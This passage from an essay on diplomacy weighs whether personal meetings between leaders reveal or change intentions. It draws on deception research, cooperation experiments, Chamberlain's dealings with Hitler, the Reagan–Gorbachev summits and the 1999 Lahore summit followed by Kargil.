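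Diplomats have some advantages over the judges in these studies. They know the subject, can ask questions, may deal with the same person for years, and can check what they hear against intelligence reports. But most of these advantages come from comparing a person's words with other evidence. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a recent lie, very few said the liar's manner had given it away at the time. Most had found out later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession.

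### Why talking still helps

People cooperate much more after a conversation, even if they can't spot liars. Daniel Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 comparisons of cooperation with and without communication, from experiments in which each person did better by being selfish but the group did better if everyone cooperated.

Balliet measured the effect in standard deviations, which allow comparison across experiments with different payoffs. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations and written messages by 0.46. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that talked face to face was more cooperative than about 89% of people in groups that could not communicate. For written messages, the figure is about 68%.

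The finding that discussion raises cooperation is the strongest experimental evidence for meeting, and it doesn't conflict with the evidence on lie detection. Suppose 40 of 100 people cooperate when they can't communicate. After a discussion, all 100 promise to cooperate and 70 do. Each participant may have expected everyone else to keep the promise, and none could have picked out the 30 who would cheat, but they were right to expect more cooperation than before. Talking changed what the speakers did, so the listeners benefited without getting better at spotting cheats.

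Psychologists have two main explanations for this effect of talk. Discussion makes people feel that they belong to one group, and it leads them to make promises that most feel bound to keep. Talk also lets people who already want to cooperate agree to do so, which is all that two benign states in a stag hunt need.

None of this carries over easily to a meeting between enemies. Most students who make promises to other students are the kind of people who keep them, and little is at stake. A hostile leader will promise whatever gets his rival to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes mention a formal model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay (2013) in which states in a security dilemma can only talk, at no cost to themselves. Acharya and Ramsay offer it as support for offensive realism. Yoder and Haynes reply that it does not refute Kydd, because it leaves out costly signals. They are right, but the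 model does describe a summit at which two leaders only exchange assurances.

Balliet's result therefore gives more support to Wheeler's claim that contact changes what leaders want than to Holmes's claim that it reveals what they already want.

### The dispute over mirror neurons

Holmes relied on mirror neurons to explain how people read intentions in person, an explanation that has since drawn criticism. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma discovered the cells in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s, in work on simple actions such as grasping food.

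Research on mirror neurons later moved from actions to intentions. Marco Iacoboni and colleagues (2005) scanned volunteers' brains while they watched clips of a hand picking up a cup. In one clip the table was laid for tea, which suggested that the person was about to drink. In another the tea was over, which suggested clearing up. A brain area that researchers associate with mirror neurons responded more to a grasp in these settings than to the same grasp against an empty background. The team concluded that the area helps people work out why someone is acting.

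Critics objected, first, that the volunteers could have inferred from the setting alone what the hand was going to do, so the brain activity might have followed the inference without producing it. Second, if people understand actions by simulating them, damage to the brain areas that do the simulating should destroy understanding. Gregory Hickok (2009) argued that it often does not, since some patients with brain damage can no longer produce certain movements or speech sounds but still understand them in others.

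In their 2022 review, *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that mirror neuron brain areas help people process observed movements at a basic level, such as telling one kind of grip from another, but do not contribute directly to inferring someone's intentions.

This is a problem for Holmes's mechanism. Even in the favorable reading, the experiments concern a hand and a cup, and a head of government's plans for a neighboring country are not visible in a movement. Holmes could drop the mirror neurons and still claim that people learn a lot about each other in person, since that claim does not depend on which cells are involved. But the claim would then need evidence about how accurately people read each other, and the best such evidence is the 54% figure.

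### What leaders go by

Leaders rely on their impressions anyway. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn which evidence observers used to judge an adversary's political aims. Her three cases were the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union and British views of Nazi Germany. She argues that observers attend selectively, giving most weight to evidence that their own experience and position make prominent. She found more support for this than for the idea that they judge by an adversary's costly acts, such as treaties and interventions, or by the size of its forces. She developed the argument in a 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*.

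Political leaders pay most attention to vivid evidence, which psychologists define as information that is concrete, emotionally engaging and close at hand. A three-hour meeting with a rival is therefore more prominent to them than an inventory of his missiles. What leaders notice also depends on their own theories about what reveals a state's aims. A leader who believes that governments start wars to distract their people will watch for riots in the rival's cities, while a colleague who doubts the theory will ignore them.

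Intelligence agencies spend most of their resources on tracking the adversary's forces, which are hard to hide and easy to count. They have no comparably reliable way to learn what the adversary wants, so they tend to infer it from the forces. In the 1980s, American agencies were still describing Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions as tactical a year after Reagan had changed his mind.

This is evidence against a simple version of the rationalist view, in which everyone notices a costly act and adjusts their view of the rival. But rivals perform many costly acts, and these can suggest opposite intentions. By Yarhi-Milo's account, the Soviet Union intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980. In June 1979 it also signed SALT II, a treaty that would have limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces. An American official could reasonably have judged Soviet intentions by either fact. When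 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year, Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency. So a big enough act can still change a president's mind, even one who had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, only months before.

Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) argue in *The Personal Touch* that leaders treat the impressions they form of a counterpart in person as credible evidence of sincerity, alongside costly signals. Their main examples are Neville Chamberlain in the late 1930s and Ronald Reagan in the late 1980s. They add the Vienna summit of 1961 to show that an impression can also count against a rival.

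A leader's impression of a rival may outlast evidence against it. On the morning in May 2019 when North Korea fired short-range missiles, Donald Trump tweeted that Kim Jong-un knew Trump was with him and "does not want to break his promise to me." In the debate about Wheeler's book, Janice Gross Stein quotes the tweet as a sign of how personal Trump thought the relationship was. Like his other public statements about Kim, the tweet may also have been a negotiating tactic.

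Yarhi-Milo does not ask whether the leaders she studied were right about their rivals' intentions. She says that would require first establishing what the Soviet and German leaders believed they intended. Her evidence therefore shows that leaders give meetings a lot of weight, but not that they are right to. Historians know enough about Hitler's plans in 1938, though, to judge whether leaders read him correctly.

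### Chamberlain and Hitler

On September 15, 1938, Chamberlain flew to Berchtesgaden to meet Hitler, who was threatening Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking border region. A few days later Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but had the impression of a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word." He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. He said the crucial question was whether Hitler was telling the truth when he claimed to want racial unity and not the domination of Europe, and he believed that Hitler was.

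Hitler had signed a directive on May 30 declaring his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by force in the near future. At Munich in late September, he accepted the Sudetenland instead, and the following March his army took Prague.

William & Mary's *Exploring face-to-face diplomacy*, a profile of Holmes, reports that political scientists who see little value in summits often cite this episode, and that some call meeting in person dangerous. Holmes takes up Munich in his 2018 book as a case about detecting deception. His theory allows for the possibility that the cues were there and Chamberlain failed to act on them. The letter gives this some support, since he did notice Hitler's ruthlessness. But if leaders can notice such cues and disregard them, a meeting helps only those willing to learn from it, and Holmes would need a way to identify them in advance. Van de Wetering's complaint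 that Wheeler's theory does not explain when such errors happen applies here too. Holmes also thinks that people read specific intentions more easily than general ones, but Chamberlain missed Hitler's plan for Czechoslovakia, which was very specific.

Lord Halifax, later Britain's foreign secretary, judged Hitler both by meeting him and by his acts. He met Hitler for three hours in November 1937 and came away with the impression that the Germans had "no policy of immediate adventure." Two weeks earlier, Hitler had told his military chiefs that he meant to take Austria and Czechoslovakia. He took Austria in March 1938.

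By September 25 Halifax had changed his mind without meeting Hitler again. Chamberlain had returned to Germany on September 22 and met Hitler at Bad Godesberg, bringing British, French and Czechoslovak agreement to hand over the areas Hitler had asked for. Hitler said this was no longer enough and demanded immediate military occupation. Halifax told his colleagues that Hitler had given Britain nothing and was dictating terms as though he had won a war. Chamberlain, who had heard the new demands in person, wanted to accept them and called Halifax's change of view "a horrible blow."

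The rationalist view accounts well for Halifax. Suppose Hitler either wanted only to unite the German-speaking peoples or wanted much more. He would have taken Austria in both cases, so an observer who was 70% sure in February 1938 that his aims were limited had no reason to be less sure in April. His later refusal of an offer that met his stated demand was more informative. If a limited Hitler would have refused it 20% of the time and an unlimited one 80% of the time, the observer's confidence should have dropped from 70% to about 37%. The refusal was informative as an act, even though it took place at a meeting. Hitler's manner had led Chamberlain to the opposite conclusion about his aims.

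Costly acts did not work quickly or on everyone. Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, took Germany's occupation of the Rhineland in March 1936 as proof that Hitler would not respect treaties, but Chamberlain still believed Hitler's aims were limited. Most of what Germany did before 1939 was consistent with either limited or wider aims, and rationalists argue that this is how a hostile state hides its intentions.

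Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe, and neither theory predicts how he reached that conclusion. He relied on Germany's past conduct and the militarization of German society, but also on what Hitler had written and what German officials were telling their own people. Talk of expansion alarms the neighbors, so a government with modest aims has little reason to broadcast it. Such talk can therefore be informative, even though words are supposed to be weak evidence of intentions. Vansittart had also been more suspicious of Germany than most of his colleagues to begin with, which partly explains why he saw the danger very early.

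A state that waits for a decisive act before judging its rival may learn too late. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in July 1937 that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it broke the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to about a third the size of Britain's. Hitler gave up little by keeping the agreement, because German shipyards could not have built up to the limit for years. He renounced it on April 28, 1939, six weeks after his troops entered Prague.

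## The end of the Cold War read both ways

Ronald Reagan, like Chamberlain, formed a good impression of a rival by meeting him, but Reagan's impression of Mikhail Gorbachev proved right. In March 1983 Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire." On May 31, 1988, a reporter in Red Square asked whether he still thought so. Reagan, standing beside Gorbachev, said he had been talking about "another time, another era."

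Kydd attributes the growth of trust between the superpowers at the end of the Cold War to a series of costly Soviet acts, while Wheeler and Holmes attribute it to four summits. The two accounts cover the same years but mostly explain different beliefs. Kydd asks why Americans came to trust the Soviet Union, while Wheeler's closest study of the INF Treaty asks why Gorbachev came to trust Reagan.

### Gorbachev's concessions as signals

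Kydd applied his model to Gorbachev in 2000, and in his 2005 book he called the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 the "first important costly signal" of peaceful Soviet aims. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to Brookings (2016), 2,692 missiles were destroyed. More than two-thirds of them were Soviet. A Soviet government that hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have been reluctant to accept those terms, or to let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories.

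The INF Treaty also benefited the Soviet Union by removing the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have hit Soviet targets within minutes. ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats, attributes the treaty to NATO's unity and Gorbachev's conclusion that giving up this whole class of missiles was better than living with the Pershings. A hostile Soviet leader might have drawn the same conclusion, especially since longer-range Soviet missiles could still reach Western Europe. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, but senators could vote for it because of the inspections without trusting Gorbachev.

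Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988 and finished in February 1989. An expansionist government would not readily give up a neighbor it had fought for eight years to control, though it might abandon a war it was losing. Some American officials would not believe in the withdrawal until they saw it. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, bet a State Department colleague $25 that the Soviets would not pull out while Reagan was in office. He paid a few months later, after Moscow had agreed to a withdrawal timetable.

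On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without waiting for NATO to do the same. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under attack. NATO's planners had feared a sudden armored offensive, which would have needed these forces. Yet the speech did not convince the advisers of President-elect George H. W. Bush. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, suggested on television that Gorbachev was interested in making trouble within the Western alliance.

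The last signal was Gorbachev's restraint in 1989, when he let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe while several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks. Under the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow had claimed a right to intervene wherever a communist government was in danger, and it had sent tanks into Czechoslovakia in 1968. A hostile Soviet Union would have lost both its buffer against the West and its base for attacking the West, with little prospect of regaining either. In Kydd's account, this series of signals eventually persuaded even the most suspicious observers.

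The order in which Americans changed their minds about the Soviet Union makes sense under Bayes' rule if the later Soviet acts were harder for a hostile state to imitate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official in 1987 was 20% sure that Soviet aims were peaceful. He thought a benign Soviet Union would sign the INF Treaty 90% of the time and a hostile one in need of a rest 60% of the time. The treaty should then have raised his confidence only to 27%. If he thought a benign Soviet Union would let Eastern Europe go 80% of the time and a hostile one 5% of the time, the events of 1989 should have raised it to 86%. An official who barely reacted to the treaty but changed his mind in 1989 may have been judging the evidence sensibly.

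The size of a concession does not always predict how an adversary interprets it. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev's government announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, more than twice Gorbachev's figure, and American officials misjudged it. Bowen's *Getting Your Message Across* (2021) compares those cuts with Gorbachev's and seven other Soviet attempts at reassurance. He argues that American officials believed a signal when the Soviet leader had risked his own position to send it, by going against the army or other powerful groups at home. Gorbachev's cuts fit this argument well. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, left his post at the time of the UN speech. Bowen's theory would improve Kydd's, because a concession that hurts the country may carry little risk for its leader.

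### Reforms at home

American opinion of the Soviet Union began to change before the INF Treaty was signed, which suggests that the treaty was not the first convincing signal. Officials were already debating in April 1986 whether the Soviet Union was really changing, and by 1987 several senior ones thought it was. By then they had seen mostly domestic reform. In December 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that this made an impression on some of Gorbachev's severest skeptics. Censorship loosened under glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. The number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988.

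Some political scientists argue that liberal reforms such as releasing dissidents get around the problem of finding a first step of the right size, which is hardest when trust is low. A government that releases a dissident runs almost no risk of being cheated. A Soviet leader who wanted a freer country would benefit from the release whatever Washington did, so he could make a dramatic gesture even though he distrusted the Americans.

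The reforms would reassure a rival only if it believed that governments that liberalize at home also tend to be less aggressive abroad. Americans who saw the Cold War as a struggle over ideology were inclined to believe this. But Gorbachev also wanted reform to revive the economy, and a hostile Soviet Union with a healthier economy would have been more dangerous. Economic reform was therefore weaker evidence of peaceful intentions than the release of prisoners, which did little for the economy.

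### Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington and Moscow

*Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) starts from the Soviet side. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 with advisers who thought that each superpower was arming largely out of fear of the other. He accepted that the size and layout of the Soviet army gave Western governments reason to worry, which Wheeler counts as security dilemma sensibility. But Gorbachev could not safely act on it until he knew whether Reagan would take advantage of him.

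The Geneva summit in November 1985 gave Gorbachev some reassurance. He and Reagan declared that neither country would seek military superiority. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, which Washington rejected. Later that year he overruled his generals and the KGB to accept on-site inspections of military activities in Europe. At Reykjavik that October, he and Reagan nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, which Gorbachev wanted confined to the laboratory.

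Wheeler and colleagues think Reykjavik was the turning point despite this failure. Afterward, they say, Gorbachev considered Reagan's intentions peaceful, unlike those of the hawks around him, who he thought wanted SDI for a first strike. He told Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, that he could work with Reagan. In February 1987 he stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition of an INF treaty. In June he accepted inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July he agreed to eliminate shorter-range missiles and those in Asia as well.

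These concessions could have hurt Gorbachev if Reagan had bad intentions or was unable to deliver. Reagan's party had lost the Senate in November 1986, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was weakening him. If the talks had failed, Soviet hard-liners would have had a case against Gorbachev. Wheeler and colleagues treat his willingness to run these risks as evidence that he trusted Reagan. In Bowen's account, Americans believed Gorbachev because he was willing to run risks at home. Both could be true, since trust in Reagan could have led Gorbachev to take risks that then led Americans to trust him.

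Wheeler and colleagues use the inspections to challenge the idea that verification is a substitute for trust, which they trace to American policy for most of the Cold War. A government that lets foreign inspectors into its missile plants exposes itself to spying, so it has to trust them somewhat first. When Moscow accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, officials in Washington worried about Soviet inspectors in American plants and scaled back their own demands. Even so, they concede that verification achieved something trust could not, because neither leader could have won over his own skeptics without the inspections.

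In Holmes and Wheeler's account, each of the four summits built on what the leaders had worked out at the previous one. After the Washington summit in December 1987, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the visit had shown how much "the human factor" mattered in international politics. He had come to see the Americans as people with ordinary motives and feelings, which is close to what Wheeler means by humanization. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the chemistry between them had produced "something very close to a friendship."

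Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met far more often than their leaders did. Kieninger writes that Shultz treated arms control as a continuous exercise in building confidence, and quotes him as saying that "trust is the coin of the realm." Shevardnadze, who had replaced the dour Andrei Gromyko in 1985, was willing to discuss human rights, and by 1987 he was trying to change the system as well as granting visas in particular cases. Jack Matlock, Reagan's main adviser on Soviet affairs, thought this did more than anything else to convince Shultz that the two men had compatible goals. So even here, where the personal relationship seems strongest, Shultz was watching what Shevardnadze did.

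In September 1987 Shevardnadze told Shultz privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and Shultz believed him. This is the best evidence for the relational view in this case, because Shevardnadze risked little by making the promise in private. Gates, who lacked Shultz's relationship with Shevardnadze, was still betting against a withdrawal that winter.

### Who changed their minds first

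Sorting the evidence by date helps to separate the effects of the meetings from those of the acts.

| Date | Meetings and Soviet acts | What people on each side thought |
|---|---|---|
| April–October 1985 | Gorbachev freezes missile deployments in Europe, halts nuclear tests and tells the Afghan leader to prepare for a Soviet withdrawal | Reagan expects no change in Soviet goals |
| November 1985 | Geneva summit | A US intelligence estimate calls Gorbachev's domestic measures "activist but essentially conservative" |
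| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit | Gorbachev says he can work with Reagan, but criticizes him harshly to the Politburo |
| December 1986–July 1987 | Sakharov's release; main INF concessions | Shultz reports that the Soviet Union is changing |
| December 1987 | Washington summit and INF Treaty | Gorbachev speaks of the human factor |
| May 1988 | Afghan withdrawal begins; Moscow summit | Reagan takes back "evil empire" |
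| June–December 1988 | Party conference approves political reform; UN speech | Skeptics at the CIA lose much of their case, but Bush's advisers remain doubtful |
| 1989 | Communist governments fall; Bush and Gorbachev meet at Malta in December | Intelligence analysts are still divided in April; by fall Bush says he wants the reforms to succeed |

Reagan took back the phrase "evil empire" six months before Gorbachev's UN speech and more than a year before Eastern Europe's revolutions, so the two costliest signals cannot explain his change of mind. By then he had met Gorbachev at four summits, signed the INF Treaty and watched the first troops leave Afghanistan. He had also seen a good deal of domestic reform, and on the eve of the Moscow summit Matlock, by then ambassador to Moscow, told him that new proposals from the party leadership meant the Soviet Union would never be the same.

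Reagan's remark in Red Square is imperfect evidence of his private belief. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, found that Gorbachev had asked him through a back channel in March to say something of the kind. Reagan may have meant it and also been doing Gorbachev a favor. If so, the favor is modest evidence of a bond, because it strengthened Gorbachev at home and did little for Reagan with conservatives in his own party.

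The people who knew the Soviet leaders best tended to change their minds about them earliest. Shultz and Reagan did so before the intelligence agencies, and Margaret Thatcher decided in 1984, before Gorbachev took office, that she could do business with him. Declassified CIA assessments from the period show that analysts changed their minds slowly. An estimate from April 1989 recorded that some analysts still saw Gorbachev's policies as an attempt to gain breathing space, while others saw a fundamental rethinking. It called the Soviet Union the West's principal adversary for the foreseeable future.

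That pattern fits the relational view, but it has other explanations. Reagan wanted to talk to Soviet leaders, and had written to them privately, before he met any of them as president, so the people who sought meetings may also have been the easiest to persuade. Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies judge an adversary mainly by its forces, and Soviet forces had barely shrunk by early 1989. Bush had met Gorbachev several times before becoming president, yet he still ordered a long review of policy toward the Soviet Union.

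Memoirs make the problem worse, because memoirists wrote knowing that the Cold War had ended well. In his memoirs, Gorbachev calls his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a milestone. But in his report to the Politburo at the time, he complained that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the military-industrial complex. Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, recalled that after Reykjavik Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan to his inner circle as he had before. Yet two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook." He may have been playing to hard-liners. Still, the documents from 1986 and 1987 suggest that Gorbachev was warier than the recollections do.

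### Would the concessions have come without the meetings?

Much of the program existed before Gorbachev met Reagan. Hunt and Reynolds report that Chernyaev had outlined it as early as 1982, when Leonid Brezhnev was still in power. He wanted to leave Afghanistan, stop intervening in Eastern Europe, remove the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, cut the armed forces and open the borders. All four of Kydd's signals are on that list. Gorbachev had also frozen missile deployments, halted nuclear tests and warned the Afghans before Geneva.

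Gorbachev made his largest concession, not using force to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power, when his personal relationship with the American president was weakest. Reagan left office in January 1989. Bush kept his distance for months and did not hold a summit with Gorbachev until December, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. Perhaps Gorbachev's trust in Reagan outlasted the presidency and made him less afraid that the West would exploit his restraint. But he could also have concluded that using force would wreck his reforms at home, whoever was in the White House.

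The meetings probably mattered more for the INF Treaty. At Reykjavik the two leaders had agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, so the deal was nearly finished once Gorbachev dropped his conditions on SDI. But that shows the value of bargaining in person, which does not require a personal bond. Wheeler and colleagues leave open whether Gorbachev would have accepted the European inspections in 1986 if he had never met Reagan in Geneva.

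The strongest evidence for the relational reading is that Gorbachev kept making concessions without getting equal ones in return. A benign state in Kydd's model would have stopped once its cooperation went unreturned. Van de Wetering remarks that Gorbachev seemed to be the one going out of his way. Wheeler and colleagues argue that he kept going because he could see that Washington was not exploiting him. According to Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, the administration had rules against trying to overthrow the Soviet system, letting other quarrels stop arms control talks, and gloating over Soviet concessions.

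A rationalist could accept this explanation without mentioning a bond, because a partner who passes up chances to exploit you gives evidence about his type. A simpler possibility is that the concessions required little trust in Reagan. Chernyaev said that Gorbachev was motivated partly by a belief that nobody was going to attack the Soviet Union, which had thousands of other nuclear weapons. If Gorbachev already believed that, the concessions did not feel very dangerous to him. Wheeler and colleagues reply that Soviet generals thought the concessions dangerous, and that Akhromeyev accused the negotiator who favored inspections of treason. But the generals' fears show that Gorbachev took a political risk, not how much he feared the United States.

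### The explanation from Soviet decline

Many scholars think that signals and summits did little to end the Cold War, and that Moscow gave up the contest because it could no longer afford it. Hunt and Reynolds put military spending at 20 to 30 percent of Soviet output, while the economy was falling further behind the West's. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the best-known case that these pressures drove the change in Soviet policy.

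Soviet economic decline is a more direct rival to Wheeler's account than to Kydd's. Kydd's model takes a government's preferences as given, so it is compatible with economic trouble having turned a hostile Soviet Union into a benign one. But decline does affect how much the Soviet signals should have conveyed. An exhausted hostile state would also want cheaper defense and a few quiet years, and the CIA's skeptics suspected that this was the Soviet motive. Their suspicion was a reasonable explanation for a missile treaty, but a weaker one for giving up Eastern Europe, since a state that planned to resume the contest would have wanted to keep its best position.

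Even in Eastern Europe, Soviet decline made withdrawal less of a sacrifice. Savranskaya, in *The Logic of 1989*, describes how Soviet leaders came to see the region as a burden when they had once thought of it as a crown jewel. Hostile and benign states alike find it easier to give up a region that is no longer worth keeping.

Economic decline seems not to have been enough by itself to end the Cold War. The Soviet economy was already in trouble in 1983, when the Soviets walked out of arms control talks. Wheeler and colleagues add that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, Gorbachev's closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, would probably have continued the confrontation under the same economic pressure. Nobody can test this, but both men had records as party conservatives. It is hard to picture either of them releasing Sakharov and then giving up control of Poland. Wheeler and colleagues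 accept that the weak economy made it possible for Gorbachev to win support for his policy at home. Suri's *Explaining the End of the Cold War* similarly gives leaders a prominent place alongside economic and social change.

Forsberg's *Power, interests and trust* compares Soviet relations with West Germany and Japan, where Soviet decline was the same but the level of trust differed. Both countries were rich and had territorial grievances against Moscow. Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990, but he did not return the islands that the Soviet Union had taken from Japan in 1945. Forsberg argues that power and interests cannot explain the difference, and that communication built trust between Moscow and Bonn that Moscow and Tokyo never had.

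Forsberg's comparison of East Germany with the southern Kuril Islands, which Japan claimed, shows that Soviet weakness did not determine what Moscow gave up or to whom. But the two cases differed in too many ways to show that trust explains the outcomes. East Germany was collapsing in 1990 as its citizens left for the West, so Gorbachev would have needed force to hold it. He was under no such pressure over the islands. He faced nationalist critics at home and could keep the islands by doing nothing.

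### What the case can and cannot decide

The end of the Cold War counts against Wheeler's claim that a bond usually has to form before friendly signals can work, because most of the American officials who came to trust Gorbachev never had a bond with him. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst later said that skeptics could plausibly expect a return to Brezhnev's methods until the autumn of 1988, by which time Gorbachev had pushed reform through a party conference and removed several conservatives. Gorbachev's actions convinced these officials, though slowly. The delay also fits poorly with the simplest rationalist account.

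There is also little sign that the two governments came to want each other's security for its own sake. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability in the START talks on long-range nuclear weapons to tip the nuclear balance in its favor, and that the 1991 treaty was a victory for the American conception of stability over the Soviet one. Reagan may have personally cared about Soviet security while his negotiators, and Bush's, pursued an advantage. But if the leaders had identified with each other's interests in the full sense Wheeler has in mind, we would expect their largest arms treaty to reflect it more.

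Scholars dispute whether either side was ever confident of the other's intentions. In his book's chapter on these years, *The End of the Cold War*, Rosato goes through the early arms initiatives, the INF Treaty, the Afghan withdrawal and the conventional cuts. Consistent with his general argument, he thinks that uncertainty persisted throughout. Bush's caution in 1989 supports this view, and so does the worry of Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, who predicted that spring that Gorbachev would fail and that someone more hostile would replace him. A government could have this worry about the Soviet Union even if it was nearly sure of Gorbachev's own intentions.

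The biggest open question in this case is what changed Reagan's mind. Every summit between 1985 and 1988 followed Soviet concessions or came with new ones, so whenever Gorbachev made a good impression, Reagan also had a reason to think it accurate. Kydd does not present his history as a test of his model, and nearly any sequence of events would fit one of its equilibria. To separate the effect of the meetings from that of the concessions, historians would need a record of Reagan revising his view of Gorbachev right after a meeting and before the next Soviet act, or right after a Soviet act and before the next meeting. The published notes of the summits mostly record what the leaders told each other.

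Gorbachev also seems to have been sincere, which limits what his case can show about how accurately leaders judge an adversary's trustworthiness. A president who trusted every charming adversary would have been right about him, and so would one who trusted any government that signed a treaty and withdrew its troops. A hostile Soviet leader who attended the same summits and was tempted to make the same concessions would have tested both theories better.

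## Does trust between leaders become trust between states?

Reagan's trust in Gorbachev did not pass to Bush when Reagan left office in January 1989, and Gorbachev resigned in December 1991. If trust between rivals is a bond between two people, it may end when either leaves office. It may also never extend to the ministries and armies that carry out the leaders' decisions.

Leaders change often. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, followed 1,156 national leaders between 1960 and 2013 and counted 955 departures in 6,023 years of rule, or about 16% a year. If two rival leaders each faced that risk independently, the chance that both were still in power would be 18% after five years and about 3% after ten, the length of New START.

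Leaders who stay in office may still be unable to keep their promises, a problem Wheeler calls "capacity vulnerability." The term covers a leader's doubts about whether his counterpart can keep his word, as well as cases in which two leaders trust each other completely but one cannot persuade his own generals that the other side deserves trust.

With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier (*g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1), a benign state has to be 67% sure that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself. A leader who is 95% sure of his counterpart's goodwill must also be about 70% sure that the counterpart's army will obey. If the loss from betrayal rises to 4, he must be about 94% sure. So the more dangerous the issue, the less a leader can rely on trust in a counterpart who might not control the army.

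### Lahore and Kargil

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, started talking soon afterward. Wheeler told Jervis and colleagues that the two men did not bond at their first two formal meetings but did at a private lunch during the UN General Assembly that September. Their officials also met that autumn but made no progress, mainly because of Kashmir, which both countries claim.

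In *I Had Gone to Lahore With a Message of Goodwill*, Wheeler calls Vajpayee's next move a "leap of trust," like the "leap in the dark" described earlier. On February 20, 1999, Vajpayee crossed the border on the first bus to run between Delhi and Lahore in half a century. He then visited the Minar-e-Pakistan, a tower on the spot where the Muslim League called in 1940 for a separate Muslim state. No Indian prime minister had gone there before, and Pakistani governments had taken the lack of a visit as a sign that India did not accept Pakistan's right to exist. Vajpayee wrote in the visitors' book that India wanted a united, stable and prosperous Pakistan.

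In a day and a half, the two leaders broke a deadlock that had held up their officials for months. Sharif accepted mild wording on Kashmir, although his army had pressed him not to give way. The two governments promised to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, continue their moratoriums on nuclear testing, and reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. Working groups were supposed to turn these promises into a treaty by the middle of the year.

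General Pervez Musharraf, the Pakistani army chief, stayed away from the welcoming ceremony, according to Rediff (2018). In early May India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and taken the heights near Kargil. Both sides lost many men and made nuclear threats before American diplomacy helped end the fighting. On October 12 a military coup removed Sharif, and Musharraf took power.

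The trust built at Lahore had made India easier to surprise. Wheeler reports that after the summit India cut back its surveillance flights near the Line of Control and played down reports of Pakistani military activity. By Keating and Ruzicka's test this was a sign of trust, so some of Vajpayee's confidence seems to have spread through his government. The Pakistani army, however, had reportedly begun preparing the operation before the two prime ministers met.

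Whether this was a case of trust failing to spread depends on what Sharif knew. Musharraf says he briefed Sharif on the operation on January 29, February 5 and March 12. Niaz Naik, who said he was Pakistan's go-between in secret talks on Kashmir, said Sharif knew nothing of the incursion until late April. Sharif told the political scientist S. Paul Kapur in 2006 that Musharraf had misled him. Wheeler thought in 2009 that Sharif had probably approved an operation without knowing how far across the line it would go.

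If Musharraf's version is right, Vajpayee misjudged Sharif much as Chamberlain misjudged Hitler, and we can learn little from the case about armies and ministries. Even Wheeler's version is a problem for the relational view. A prime minister who approved any such operation either failed to see what it would do to Vajpayee or was too weak to stop his generals. Wheeler concedes that failing to see it would amount to a complete lack of security dilemma sensibility, and his theory makes that sensibility a precondition for bonding.

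The prime ministers' friendship could not easily change the generals' aims. Vajpayee said that the bomb gave India the confidence to make peace, but key Pakistani commanders appear to have concluded that it let them seize ground in Kashmir without risking a wider war. Vajpayee may have been right about Sharif's type and still wrong about Pakistan's, because the people deciding what Pakistani troops would do had different preferences from Sharif's.

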